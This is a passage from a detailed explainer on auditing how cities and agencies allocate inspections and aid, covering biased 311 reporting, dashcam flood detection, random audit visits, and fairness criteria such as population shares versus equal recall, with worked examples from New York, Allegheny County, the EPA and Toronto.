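Liu and colleagues tested their estimated reporting delays against Tropical Storm Isaias, which brought down many trees at a known time. On August 4, 2020, the parks department received 15,266 requests, compared with about 200 on a normal day. The researchers measured the actual delay as the time from the storm's arrival to the first report of each tree. When they sorted the trees into 30 groups by estimated delay, the group averages had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual delays. For individual trees, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is thus much better at estimating the delay for a type of problem in a neighbourhood than for a particular tree.

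Estimating reporting delays from duplicate reports misses problems in the parts of a neighbourhood that nobody passes. If half of Riverside's fallen trees lie on busy streets and the other half lie where no one ever reports them, only the trees on busy streets enter the data, and Riverside's residents appear to report quickly. The city must also record which reports are duplicates, and New York's parks department does so only for requests it inspects, which were 63 percent of the total. The absolute delays are less reliable than the comparisons between places, because the model treats about two-thirds of problems as ones that would never attract a second report.

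The method is poorly suited to floods because water may drain away before a second person calls, and people who live around the same flooded street may talk to each other, so their reports aren't independent. Rates estimated from trees can't be used instead, because they correlated only weakly with the rates for floods. Even where the method works, it estimates how many problems went unreported in a district but not which areas had them.

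### Inspections that follow a schedule

Balachandar and colleagues needed inspections that did not begin with a complaint. New York does some inspections routinely, such as rating every street from 1 to 10 about once a year. Rodent inspections were harder to use because the city makes some in response to complaints and others block by block, and its data don't distinguish between the two. The researchers kept a rodent inspection only if inspectors had visited many other buildings in the same tract that week. The rule is sensible, but inspections prompted by a burst of complaints from one tract could look like a scheduled sweep.

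They trained a graph neural network, a type of model that passes information between neighbouring areas. One version learned from both the inspectors' ratings and residents' reports, another only from the reports. Each trained on 18 months of data and then predicted the next six months. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and what happened, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

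| Training data | Correlation with later inspection ratings | Correlation with later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reports | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |

An agency that chose the model that best predicted reports would have chosen the one that gave almost no information about the condition of the streets. The two columns don't cover the same set of problems, since ratings exist for five types of complaint and reports for 139, but the reversal in the models' ranking is too large to dismiss.

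Reports and inspections did not contribute equally to the 0.53. For four of the five types, reports had little value for predicting ratings, and most of the accuracy came from earlier inspections of the same places. Rodents were the exception. When Balachandar and colleagues withheld most of the rodent ratings, a model trained only on the remaining ratings became nearly useless, while the model that also had reports still made fair predictions. Reports can thus supplement a small number of inspections, but only for problems where reports and inspection ratings are related.

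For the other 134 types, including flooding, the model has no ratings, so it uses the average reporting pattern of the five types that do. This worked on simulated data in which reporting behaviour was similar across types. Nobody can check it on the real data, because there are no ratings for these 134 types.

Scheduled inspections can also be unevenly distributed. Street ratings cover the whole city, but rodent sweeps concentrate on particular blocks at any one time, and restaurant inspections happen only where there are restaurants. Even after visits that followed complaints are removed, the remaining inspections are not a random sample, so an auditor comparing groups should check how many took place in each group's areas. The date of each inspection also matters. Balachandar and colleagues assumed that a rating stays the same until the next inspection, which is reasonable for cracked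 asphalt but not for a flood.

### Floods in street images

BayFlood, a method developed by Franchi and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to find floods in dashcam images, so it does not depend on residents' reports or inspections. The researchers estimated the model's errors by labelling 1,000 images by hand, and BayFlood's spatial model corrects for them.

Of 500 images that the vision-language model had marked as flooded, 65.8 percent showed a flood. Of 500 it had marked as dry, 0.6 percent did. An image marked as flooded was therefore about 110 times as likely to show a flood as one marked as dry, which is a strong signal. But nearly all the images were marked as dry. The model flagged about 0.2 percent of the 926,212 images, or roughly 1,900, of which about 1,200 would be real floods. If 0.6 percent of the rest also showed floods, it missed some 5,500, which means it caught fewer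 than one flooded image in five. (The 0.6 percent comes from just three images, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 16,000.)

The spatial model assumes that the vision-language model misses the same share of floods everywhere, and it can correct for missed floods if that is true. If the vision-language model misses a larger share on poorly lit streets, the estimated risk will be too low in neighbourhoods with more of those streets.

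In one validation, Franchi and colleagues fitted BayFlood to 30 percent of the images and tested it on the other 70 percent. Its AUC for predicting which tracts had a flooded image confirmed by hand was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for smoothing alone between neighbouring tracts. This shows that the spatial model uses the images well, but the validation has the same weakness as predicting later reports. The test images came from the same fleet of cars on the same day, so a street that no driver used is missing from both sets.

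For a more independent check, the researchers compared the risk estimates with evidence they had kept out of the model. High-risk tracts were 1.4 times as likely as others to have a flood report and twice as likely to have a flood sensor, and they included lower ground. They also contained somewhat more land where the city's stormwater map predicts deep flooding, but that difference was not statistically significant.

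Franchi and colleagues then looked for high-risk tracts with no flood report, no sensor and no flooding predicted by the city's map. These tracts had 113,738 residents, about 11 percent of everyone living in high-risk tracts. The researchers classed a tract as high-risk if it had a confirmed flooded image, or if its estimated risk exceeded that of the lowest quarter of tracts with one. The total was smaller when they counted only tracts with a confirmed image. A single flooded street can put a whole tract on the list, so the total may include people who had no flooding near their homes.

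At the same estimated risk, 311 reports were less likely in poorer tracts, more Hispanic tracts and tracts with fewer children. The gap in sensor data was mainly due to limited coverage. About 928,000 of the million people in high-risk tracts had no sensor in their tract, even though the researchers counted every site used up to December 2024. Only 67 sensors were active during the storm.

Cameras and sensors don't cover the city evenly either. The dashcams belong mostly to drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft, so they record the places where passengers travel. Coverage was good overall, with a median of 220 images per tract and fewer than 50 in only 5.2 percent of tracts. But drivers who see deep water ahead will often turn around, so the worst-flooded streets may go unphotographed. FloodNet, the partnership that runs the sensors, chooses sites in flood-prone areas partly by consulting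 residents. A neighbourhood that took little part could therefore lack sensors as well as reports.

Sensors are a useful check because they measure water whether or not anyone reports it. Qin and colleagues trained a neural network on New York's flood reports. It predicted other reports fairly well (an AUC of 0.764) but floods recorded by sensors much less well (0.608). A network trained only on sensor data predicted reports no better than chance. When the researchers added a separate reporting step to the first model, still trained only on reports, its AUC for sensor-recorded floods rose to 0.852. This is encouraging for models that separate floods from reports. But the score pools different days, and the model relied more on rain and tides than on the features of each street. Some of the accuracy must come from distinguishing wet days from dry ones, which doesn't help an agency choose between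 streets on the same day.

Better image models will reduce some of these errors. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes a model, trained specifically to recognise floods, that misread only five of 1,821 test images. But flooded images outnumbered dry ones in that collection by 2.6 to one, whereas fewer than one in a hundred of the New York images seems to show a flood. If a model wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the dry New York images, it would produce nearly 2,800 false alarms. The right test for an audit is therefore ordinary street footage from each neighbourhood.

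### Random visits to unreported areas

An agency can collect the missing evidence by reserving some inspections for randomly chosen unreported areas. Its ordinary visits go to the areas the model ranks highest, so they show how often the model was right about those areas but not what it missed in lower-ranked ones. Similarly, Casey and colleagues inspected only blocks with a predicted probability between 0.5 and 0.9 to avoid wasting visits, so they couldn't learn how many rats lived on blocks where the model predicted none.

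Suppose 2,000 areas have sent no report after a storm. The disadvantaged group is a majority in 800 of them and a minority in the other 1,200. The agency wants to estimate the event rate, the percentage of areas that flooded, separately for each set. It expects a rate of about 20 percent and wants a margin of error of 8 points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence. The number of visits needed in each set is

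n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.08² = 96

This formula assumes a very large number of areas. Because each set is limited, the agency can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of areas in the set. This reduces the requirement to 86 visits in the first set and 89 in the second. The results might look like this.

| | Group is a majority | Group is a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported areas | 800 | 1,200 |
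| Random visits | 86 | 89 |
| Visits that found flooding | 26 | 9 |
| Estimated event rate, with margin | 30% (21–39%) | 10% (4–16%) |
| Estimated unreported floods | 242 | 121 |
| Areas that reported a flood | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated reporting rate, with margin | 20% (16–26%) | 50% (38–71%) |

The reporting rate in the last row is the number of areas that reported a flood divided by the number that flooded, which is 60/302 in the first set and 120/241 in the second. This calculation requires no assumptions about neighbouring areas or demographics. The agency can also compare the event rate in each set with the model's average inferred probability. If inspectors found floods in 30 percent of the areas where the disadvantaged group lives and the model's average for those areas is 18 percent, the model is underestimating floods there.

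These 175 visits are more than the whole list of 100 in the New York exercise. The agency could instead reserve 20 visits after each storm, ten in each set, and combine the results. Ten storms would give 100 visits per set, enough for the 8-point margin on the average event rate over those storms. The agency would need more visits, about 290 per set, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between event rates of 20 and 30 percent. A small programme can therefore reveal a large failure of the model within a few years but might never confirm or rule out a modest one.

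The agency can give areas different chances of a visit, as long as it knows each area's chance and none is zero. If it visits a random one in five of the areas with high inferred probabilities and one in twenty of the rest, each flooded area found in the first group represents five flooded areas, and each in the second represents twenty. Liu and colleagues proposed sending more proactive inspections to neighbourhoods that report slowly, and New York's parks department was considering the idea. Choosing inspection sites at random within those neighbourhoods would let the same visits serve as a measurement. Visiting clusters of adjacent areas saves travel but yields less information per visit, because neighbouring areas tend to flood together.

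Inspectors also need a fixed procedure, because a crew that looks longer is more likely to find something. Each visit should cover a set number of randomly chosen street segments in the area. For floods, the crew has to arrive within hours or rely on evidence such as debris lines and residents' accounts. Sending a second crew to some of the areas would show how often inspectors disagree. The rat inspections in Washington suggest that they could disagree often.

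An agency that mainly wants to choose between two models can make fewer visits by skipping the areas that both would select. Suppose two lists of 100 areas have 60 in common. Any difference in how many floods the lists contain must come from the 40 areas unique to each, so the agency could inspect a random 25 of those from each list. By the calculation that Casey and colleagues made for their own samples of 25, this would have about a 78 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 55 versus 85 percent. After Ida, 50 such visits could have shown whether the heterogeneous model's list contained many more or many fewer floods than the homogeneous model's.

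## Should inspections follow population or need?

Inspections should follow need when the agency can measure need without much bias. When it can't, population shares are a substitute, but the argument for them depends on three premises that can fail. The first is that nobody knows which homes flooded, or that the only records come from residents who report at different rates. The second is that there is no good reason to expect more flooding in one group than in another. The third is that a visit helps the people who get it. If all three are true, each group's share of the visits should roughly match its share of the population, and a large gap suggests that something other than need decided where the crews went.

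The premise that a visit helps is usually the easiest to check. A crew that clears a drain helps the whole street, but if visits mostly bring fines or arrests, the auditor should worry about too many visits rather than too few. A pollution inspection burdens the factory but benefits its neighbours, so the auditor has to look at who lives nearby.

A city can also have a reason to allocate inspections by population share that doesn't depend on need. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, distinguish ranking people by need, as emergency departments do, from giving each group a fixed weight, as some vaccine programmes did so that every group got something. Setting the weights equal to population shares is a political choice. Evidence about floods can show how many flooded homes that choice would leave without a visit, but it can't refute the choice.

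### Equal shares, unequal help

Suppose a storm floods 1,000 of a city's 10,000 homes. A disadvantaged group makes up 54 percent of the population and lives in 5,400 of the homes, including 700 of the flooded ones. The city knows which homes flooded but can visit only 500 of them, so it splits the visits 54 to 46 to match the population.

| | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 5,400 | 4,600 |
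| Flooded homes | 700 | 300 |
| Visits if split by population | 270 | 230 |
| Recall | 39% | 77% |
| Visits if recall is equal | 350 | 150 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |

The share gap is zero, but a flooded household outside the group is twice as likely to get a visit as one inside it. The auditor can detect this by also measuring need share and recall. The need share is the group's percentage of all the people who have the problem, here 70 percent. Recall is the fraction of people with the problem who are served. Equal recall, where this fraction is the same in every group, would require giving the group 350 of the city's 500 visits. An auditor who looked only at population would then see a 16-point surplus and might suspect favouritism. A served share of 60 percent would also look generous, although recall would be 43 percent for the group and 67 percent for everyone else.

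Researchers have proposed equal recall as a definition of fairness under several names. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) defines an allocation of a resource between groups as fair if people in need have approximately the same chance of getting it in every group, and calls this chance the "discovery probability". *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019) applies the idea to sending doctors to regions with uncertain numbers of sick people.

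Matching the need share does not guarantee equal recall, because crews also visit dry homes. Suppose 1,000 homes are flooded, 700 of them in the group, and the city makes 1,000 visits, 700 of them to the group. The served share and the need share are both 70 percent. If crews find flooding on 40 percent of visits to the group and 70 percent of other visits, they reach 280 of the group's 700 flooded homes and 210 of the other 300. Recall is then 40 percent for the group and 70 percent for everyone else.

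Equal recall is not enough either, because it can be low for every group. If the city chose 500 of its 10,000 homes by lottery, it would on average reach 35 of the group's flooded homes and 15 of the other flooded homes, which is 5 percent of each. The served share would match the population and recall would be equal, but the group would be much worse off than when recall was unequal and 39 percent of its flooded homes were reached. An auditor should therefore report each group's recall as well as the ratio between them.

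### Can a city assume equal need?

Computer scientists call the premise that need is the same in every group "We're All Equal". *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes this assumption and an alternative, "What You See Is What You Get", both of which Friedler and colleagues had introduced earlier. Under "We're All Equal", groups do not differ in the trait that matters, so any difference in the data is a measurement error. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the data are accurate. The true trait usually can't be measured, so the choice between the two assumptions often rests on judgement.

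Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, consider a broader rule that calls for equal selection rates if and only if differences between groups come from measurement errors or unjust social conditions. For example, an employer might hire from two groups at equal rates because one had worse schools. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to show that the rule doesn't always hold.

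The rule that unjust differences between groups call for equal rates also seems to fail for emergency aid. Suppose the disadvantaged group is flooded more often because the city neglected the group's sewers for decades. Because this difference is unjust, the rule calls for equal rates of visits, which would take crews away from the people the injustice harmed. Equal rates compensate for injustice in hiring, where it lowers a group's measured qualifications, but they would make matters worse in a flood, where it raises the group's need.

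The difference also affects how an auditor should use the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb for hiring in the United States. Under the rule, a hiring rate for one group below four-fifths of another's may be a sign of discrimination. In the city with 1,000 flooded homes, equal recall, which treats every flooded household alike, means visiting 6.5 percent of the group's homes and 3.3 percent of everyone else's. The second rate is about half the first, so this allocation would fail the test.

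Equal need is a doubtful assumption for street flooding in New York because deaths from Ida were so unevenly distributed, although a death depends on the kind of home as well as on the water. The model that Agostini and colleagues used makes much the same assumption, since it uses race and income only to estimate reporting rates. That should bring each group's share of inspections closer to its share of the population, so a close match between the two is weaker support for the model than it appears.

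### Homelessness in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps some tenants facing eviction pay their rent, first come, first served. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built models that rank tenants by their chance of using homelessness services in the next 12 months. The models pick 100 people at a time, the number the county can help in a month. In each cohort of ranked tenants, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had never applied for help. The two best models picked 22 percent of the people who became homeless.

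Black people were 14 percent of the county's residents but, on average, 60 percent of those who became homeless. If 75 people became homeless, 45 would be Black and 30 would not, and the models would find 16 or 17 of the 75. If only 14 percent of the people found were Black, to match the population, the models would find about 5 percent of the Black people who became homeless and 47 percent of the others.

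Vajiac and colleagues compared recall instead. The ratio of Black people's recall to white people's averaged 1.34 for one model and 1.14 for the other. The researchers wanted this ratio to be above one, to offset the higher risk of homelessness that Black residents face. The ratio of women's recall to men's was 0.9 and 0.87 for the two models, and the researchers noted that the models slightly under-served women.

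Some of the gap between 14 and 60 percent probably comes from comparing against the whole county's population, since the programme serves only tenants facing eviction.

The gaps in recall that an auditor finds also depend on which groups the auditor compares. One of the two models found 55 percent of the people who had been homeless before but 4 percent of those who became homeless for the first time, and each group made up about half of the total. An audit of race and gender alone would have missed this difference, which was much larger than the differences by race and gender.

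The county's measure of need was imperfect because it counted people as homeless only if they used homelessness services. It missed people who slept in a car or on a friend's sofa and didn't use those services. The measure was still good, because 83 percent of the county's homeless people were in shelters in a one-day count, and the 12-month window always includes a winter, when more people seek shelter. The same measure would miss more people in a warmer city.

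The usefulness of equal recall also depends on the outcome it counts. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) ranked people in Johnson County, Kansas, by their risk of returning to jail. Among people who did return within a year, the model had selected white people at a 50 percent higher rate than non-white people. Using a different cut-off score for each group could remove this difference without reducing overall accuracy. But outreach would not necessarily help someone likely to return to jail, so the researchers ran a randomized trial at high, medium and low levels of risk. Outreach worked best for the people at highest risk, which supports using risk as the measure of need there.

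### Which polluters count most?

An agency with perfect records would still have to decide what counts as need. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) campaign to halve the rate of serious Clean Water Act violations between 2019 and 2022. The EPA was exploring machine learning to choose which facilities to warn, advise or inspect. Benami and colleagues looked at the racial make-up of the areas around those facilities.

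The campaign covered only facilities with an individual permit, which is written for one facility. A general permit covers many similar facilities, and states did not yet have to send the EPA monitoring reports for those facilities. The type of permit depends largely on the state. General permits covered 42 percent of the country's sewage treatment plants, and Virginia and North Carolina used different permit types for similar plants. Discharge limits were broadly similar under both types.

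| Type of permit | Facilities | In serious violation | Average minority share nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (excluded) | 37,804 | 29.5% | 24% |
| Individual, major facility | 3,619 | 31.7% | 30% |
| Individual, minor facility | 24,682 | 29.8% | 17% |

The average minority share was 18.7 percent around the facilities in the campaign, and would have been 21.7 percent if the campaign had included facilities with general permits. Excluding them therefore directed attention away from minority areas before any model had ranked a facility. Extending the campaign to minor facilities had a similar effect, since the average around major facilities alone was 30 percent.

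As with floods, a low count of violations may reflect little pollution or little reporting. Only about 3 percent of facilities with general permits had a serious discharge violation on record, compared with 10.5 percent of those with individual permits, which could be used to defend the exclusion. But 27 percent of facilities with general permits were in violation for failing to file reports, compared with 16 percent of those with individual permits, and a plant that files no report can't have a recorded discharge violation.

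Benami and colleagues then trained two models on the same 27 features. One predicted whether a facility would be in serious violation. In their simplified definition, this meant exceeding a limit by a set margin twice within two quarters, or by any amount four times. The margin was 40 percent for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and 20 percent for toxic ones such as most metals. The other model predicted the total excess:

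excess = Σ(percent over limit, conventional) / 40 + Σ(percent over limit, toxic) / 20

A discharge 80 percent over its limit adds 2 to the total if it is nitrogen and 4 if it is lead. The first model treats a plant just past the threshold the same as one far past it, although a few plants cause most of the excess. Among facilities with individual permits that reported nitrogen and were in serious violation, the half closest to the limit accounted for 1.8 percent of the sum of the percentages over the limit, while a single permit accounted for 40 percent.

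Each model selected 1,392 facilities. The average minority share was 16.7 percent around those chosen by violation status and 19 percent around those chosen by excess pollution. The two lists shared about half their facilities, so the average minority share must have differed by nearly 5 points between the facilities unique to each list. The status list contained more violators (97 percent versus 87 percent), while facilities on the excess list exceeded their limits by much more on average. Each model did better at its own task, and the difference in minority share came with the choice of task.

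These are plain averages over facilities, so a served share could differ. The measure of excess also treats 50 percent over a small limit the same as 50 percent over a large one, although the harm depends on the amount and the river. The selections were simulated, so the study can't show whether enforcement would have made the water cleaner.

### The oracle test

The difference between the two lists could come from the models' different objectives or from errors in their predictions. To find out which, Benami and colleagues used an "oracle test", repeating the selection with what happened in the target quarter instead of the models' predictions. Because an oracle makes no prediction errors, any difference between its status list and its excess list comes from the objective. The model's errors explain any difference between its list and the oracle's list for the same objective.

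With full knowledge, choosing by excess instead of status raised the average minority share by about 4 percentage points. The models' errors reduced that increase to about 2 points. Areas that the EPA flags as environmentally vulnerable made up 18.7 percent of the oracle's excess list and 13.5 percent of its status list.

An auditor can use an oracle to split a share gap in the same way:

served share − reference share = (served share − oracle's share) + (oracle's share − reference share)

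The first bracket is the effect of the model's errors, and the second is the difference between need, as the agency defines it, and population. Suppose the model's list has a served share of 46 percent, the oracle's list has 60 percent and the reference share is 54 percent. The gap of −8 points consists of −14 from errors and +6 from need, so the comparison with population hides almost half of the damage that the errors did. If the oracle's share were also 46 percent, the gap would still be −8, but more accurate predictions would not close it. (If the outcome is simply yes or no, all the true cases tie, and the auditor should average the oracle's share over many random selections from them.)

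*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that more flexible models predicted tax underpayment more accurately but concentrated audits even further on lower- and middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount owed instead of the chance of a violation brought audits close to those that would be chosen with perfect information, and collected more revenue. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the US tax authority, the IRS, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not use race to select them. According to SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, the disparity would reverse if the IRS knew how much each taxpayer had underpaid and audited those who had underpaid the most.

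The oracle test needs a record of what happened. The water study relied on the plants' own reports, so its oracle left out discharges that plants failed to report. For floods, random visits to areas with no reports could provide an approximate oracle.

### Criteria that conflict

A city often can't have equal shares and equal recall at once. In any group,

recall = coverage × precision / need rate

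where coverage is the fraction of the group's homes that get a visit, precision is the fraction of those visits that find flooding, and the need rate is the fraction of the group's homes that flooded. If coverage is equal, recall is equal only when precision is proportional to the need rate. A lottery meets this condition on average, because its precision equals the need rate. A perfect model has a precision of 100 percent in every group, so it can't meet the condition if need rates differ. In the city with 1,000 flooded homes, it produced recall of 39 and 77 percent. Better predictions can therefore make the conflict worse.

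The conflict can remain even when groups have equal need. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that when resources are tight and a model has less information about one group, equal recall can require sending that group most of the resources.

Equal results are harder to achieve than equal help. A committee of the Los Angeles homelessness authority reported in 2018 that Black people seemed to get housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, worked out when a policy can equalise both the help each group gets and the results of that help.

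Suppose that without a visit, 60 percent of flooded households outside the disadvantaged group recover within a month, compared with 40 percent inside it. The city visits the same fraction of households in each group, chosen at random. Recovery rates will be equal only if that fraction, multiplied by how much more a visit helps inside the group than outside it, equals the 20-point gap. If a visit raises the chance of recovery by 10 points outside the group and 50 points inside it, the difference is 40 points, so visiting half of each group brings both to 65 percent. If a visit helps both groups equally, the gap stays at 20 points whatever fraction the city visits.

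Ranking people by vulnerability does not solve this, even with a perfectly calibrated score, because the score doesn't measure how much each person would gain from help. Jo and colleagues show that adding information about these gains can narrow the difference in results, and using group membership directly can narrow it further. In the flood example, visiting 40 percent of the disadvantaged group and nobody else would bring both groups to 60 percent. But many agencies may not use race in this way, and households outside the group would get no help.

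Jo and colleagues also point out that a policy can help every group at the same rate while choosing the least vulnerable people in each. A city could meet a 54 percent target by sending crews to streets with only a few puddles. Two reasonable measures of benefit can also disagree about whom a policy favours. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examined records of homeless services using improvement, which measures what households gain, and regret, which measures how far they fall short of their best option. The two disagreed on whether the services favoured households with or without children.

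Equal recall seems the best of these criteria for emergency crews, since their visits are meant to reach people whose homes have flooded. Equal results would be a better aim for a long-term programme that can track how households recover. Both criteria require a trustworthy record of need.

### When the record of need is biased

The best defense of population shares is that a biased record of need can hide the neglect an audit is meant to find. In the earlier example, 700 homes flooded in the disadvantaged group and 300 outside it. Suppose residents report 30 percent of the group's flooded homes and 80 percent of the others, the same rates as in Riverside and Hillside. The city then receives 210 reports from the group and 240 from everyone else, and it sends a crew to every reported home.

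Crews reached 30 percent of the group's flooded homes and 80 percent of the others. An auditor who uses reports to measure need would miss this disparity, because the group made 46.7 percent of the reports and got 46.7 percent of the visits. By that measure, recall appears to be 100 percent for everybody. Comparing the group's share of visits with its share of the population gives a share gap of −7.3 points. This is less than a third of the true shortfall of 23.3 points from the need share, but it gives the auditor a reason to look further.

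Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a health programme whose algorithm was meant to find patients with high needs but measured need by the cost of their care. As a result, fewer Black patients got the support they needed. An audit that also measured need by cost could easily have missed the problem.

Theoretical work gives some further support for using population shares. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022), a rule of equal selection rates stayed robust when the data were wrong about who in the disadvantaged group qualified. According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), however, enforcing parity on labels that are wrong more often for one group can increase inequality. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), adding the same level of label error to different groups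 changed one measure of a model's accuracy 1.5 times as much for the minority group as for the majority.

But equal recall can still be a useful requirement when labels are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies a case in which some true positives in one group are wrongly labeled negative. Under certain conditions, requiring equal recall across groups during training still recovers the best possible classifier, while requiring equal selection rates does not.

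Unequal reporting distorts the need share but not recall, provided that reports are random within each group and did not influence the visits. Suppose crews had chosen homes using water sensors, without looking at the reports, and reached 270 of the group's 700 flooded homes. If the 210 reports came from a random selection of those 700, crews would have visited about 81 of the homes that reported. That is 39 percent, the same as the true recall. A city that sends crews to whoever calls completely violates the condition that reports not influence visits. A model that uses reports from neighbouring areas partly violates it, so its recall among later reports may be too high.

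Without a better measure of need, an auditor can calculate how the result depends on the difference in reporting. If everyone else reports flooding *R* times as readily as the disadvantaged group, the true ratio of the group's flooded homes to everyone else's is *R* × 210/240. With equal reporting, the group's share of need is 46.7 percent. If *R* is 1.24, the difference Agostini and colleagues estimated between white and Black New Yorkers, the share is 52 percent. It reaches 54 percent, the group's share of the population, when *R* is 1.34, and 70 percent when *R* is 2.67. If *R* is above one, the group got less than its share of need, and if *R* is above 1.34, the comparison with population understates the shortfall.

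## How do scarcity, accuracy and fairness rules change each group's share?

When one group's average score is lower than another's, its share of the inspections shrinks as inspections become scarcer and as the scores become more accurate. A random ranking instead gives every group inspections in proportion to its population, on average, however many inspections there are. A fairness rule can raise the lower-scoring group's share again. Inspectors then find fewer problems if the scores were right, but they may find more if the scores underestimated the group.

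### Why a random ranking matches the population

Suppose an agency draws *k* of *n* areas by lottery. Every area, and so every resident, has a *k*/*n* chance of an inspection, so each group's expected coverage is also *k*/*n*. When coverage is equal, each group's share of the served population matches its share of the wider population.

The four-area city has six possible pairs of areas. If a lottery picked each pair once, the agency would serve 30,000 residents over the six draws, counting repeats, and 16,200 of them would belong to the disadvantaged group. That is 54 percent, exactly the group's reference share. (The plain average of the six served shares is 50.4 percent, because the pairs differ in population. With a hundred areas on the list, the difference would be small.)

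The lottery matches population shares without using any information about floods, so a match doesn't show that a model has any. After Ida, the Gaussian process that Agostini and colleagues tested came close to the population shares, but it predicted later reports less well than either reporting model. A close match could also come from a good model in a city where every group has the same need, or from errors that happen to offset a real difference in need, and the shares alone aren't enough to tell which.

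Choosing 100 of New York's 2,044 unreported tracts at random would reach, on average, 4.9 percent of those that flooded. An auditor who finds a small share gap should therefore check how many more flooded tracts the model's list contains than a random list of the same length.

### What scarcity and accuracy do to the ratio

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, worked out what happens between a lottery and a perfect ranking. In their model, each person has a true risk, and the risks in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of one. The two groups' averages differ by Δ. The agency sees only a score:

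score = ρ × true risk + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here ρ is the accuracy, the correlation between score and true risk within a group. If ρ is zero, the score is pure noise and the ranking is a lottery. If ρ is one, the score is the true risk. The agency serves everyone whose score is above a cutoff *t*, which rises as places become scarcer. At high cutoffs, the ratio *D* of the two groups' selection rates (the fraction of each group that the agency serves) grows as

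D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

The ratio grows because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. A high cutoff is further from the centre of the lower-scoring group, so raising it removes a larger fraction of that group's remaining members. Accuracy matters because noise reduces the difference between the groups' average scores to ρΔ, which is only 0.1 if Δ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.2.

Moon and colleagues checked the formula on 20,000 simulated people, split evenly between two groups with average risks of 0.8 and 0.3. For those averages, the normal distribution gives the following results.

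| Cutoff | Accuracy | Selected from higher-scoring group | Selected from lower-scoring group | Ratio | Served share of lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 11.5% | 4.5% | 2.6 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 4.0 | 20% |

Since the groups are equal in size, each group's reference share is 50 percent. The lower-scoring group's share gap goes from −6 points to −22 with more accurate scores, and to −30 with fewer places, although nobody's true risk has changed.

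The first two rows understate the effect of accuracy, because the same cutoff selects 3 percent of people when the scores are noisy and 8 percent when they are perfect. If the agency serves 5 percent in both cases, the ratio is 1.2 with an accuracy of 0.2 and 2.9 with perfect accuracy.

The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, but the cutoff rises slowly as places are removed. Raising it from 2 to 3 removes about nine in ten places and increases the ratio from 2.6 to 4.0. If risks follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the ratio grows as a power of the cutoff instead.

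### Ratios and differences in points

The difference between two selection rates can shrink while their ratio grows. In the simulation with perfect accuracy, serving 45 percent of people meant selecting 54.8 percent of one group and 35.2 percent of the other. Serving 5 percent meant selecting 7.4 and 2.6 percent of the same groups, respectively. The difference fell from about 20 percentage points to 5, but the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.9.

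Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio of selection rates to the difference between them. When places are scarce, every selection rate is small, so the difference in percentage points will look small however the agency allocates the places. Moon and Guha made a similar argument earlier, using the shelter population of a large North American city. If the city can house only 5 percent of this population and puts families before single adults, refugee claimants, who are more often in families, have a 5.5 percent chance of housing and others have 4.4 percent. An official may see a difference of about one point, while a person outside the favoured group sees that refugee claimants' chances are 26 percent higher. Reserving 70 percent of the housing for families and 30 percent for single adults would reduce that 26 percent advantage to 13 percent.

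The share gap changes with the ratio, because the served share depends only on the ratio and the reference share. In the simulation, the lower-scoring group's served share fell from 39 to 26 percent as places became scarcer. But the difference in points shows how many people lose out. In a group of 10,000, the perfect ranking served 980 fewer people than a lottery would have when there were places for 45 percent, and 240 fewer when there were places for 5 percent. An auditor should report both the share gap and the difference in points, since a larger share gap can affect fewer people.

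### Families in Toronto and cancer patients in the United States

Moon and colleagues also calculated selection rates from two sets of real records. The first covered 583 families known to the Children's Aid Society of Toronto between 2022 and 2025. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the fraction of its notes that recorded no progress. The average score was 0.443 for families served by Inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for those served by Outer Toronto teams.

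The second set covered 135,482 American breast cancer patients. The researchers trained a model to predict death from the disease within five years, without using the patients' race. The average risk score was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients. The table shows the percentage of each group selected.

| Served overall | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
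|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.0 | 96.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
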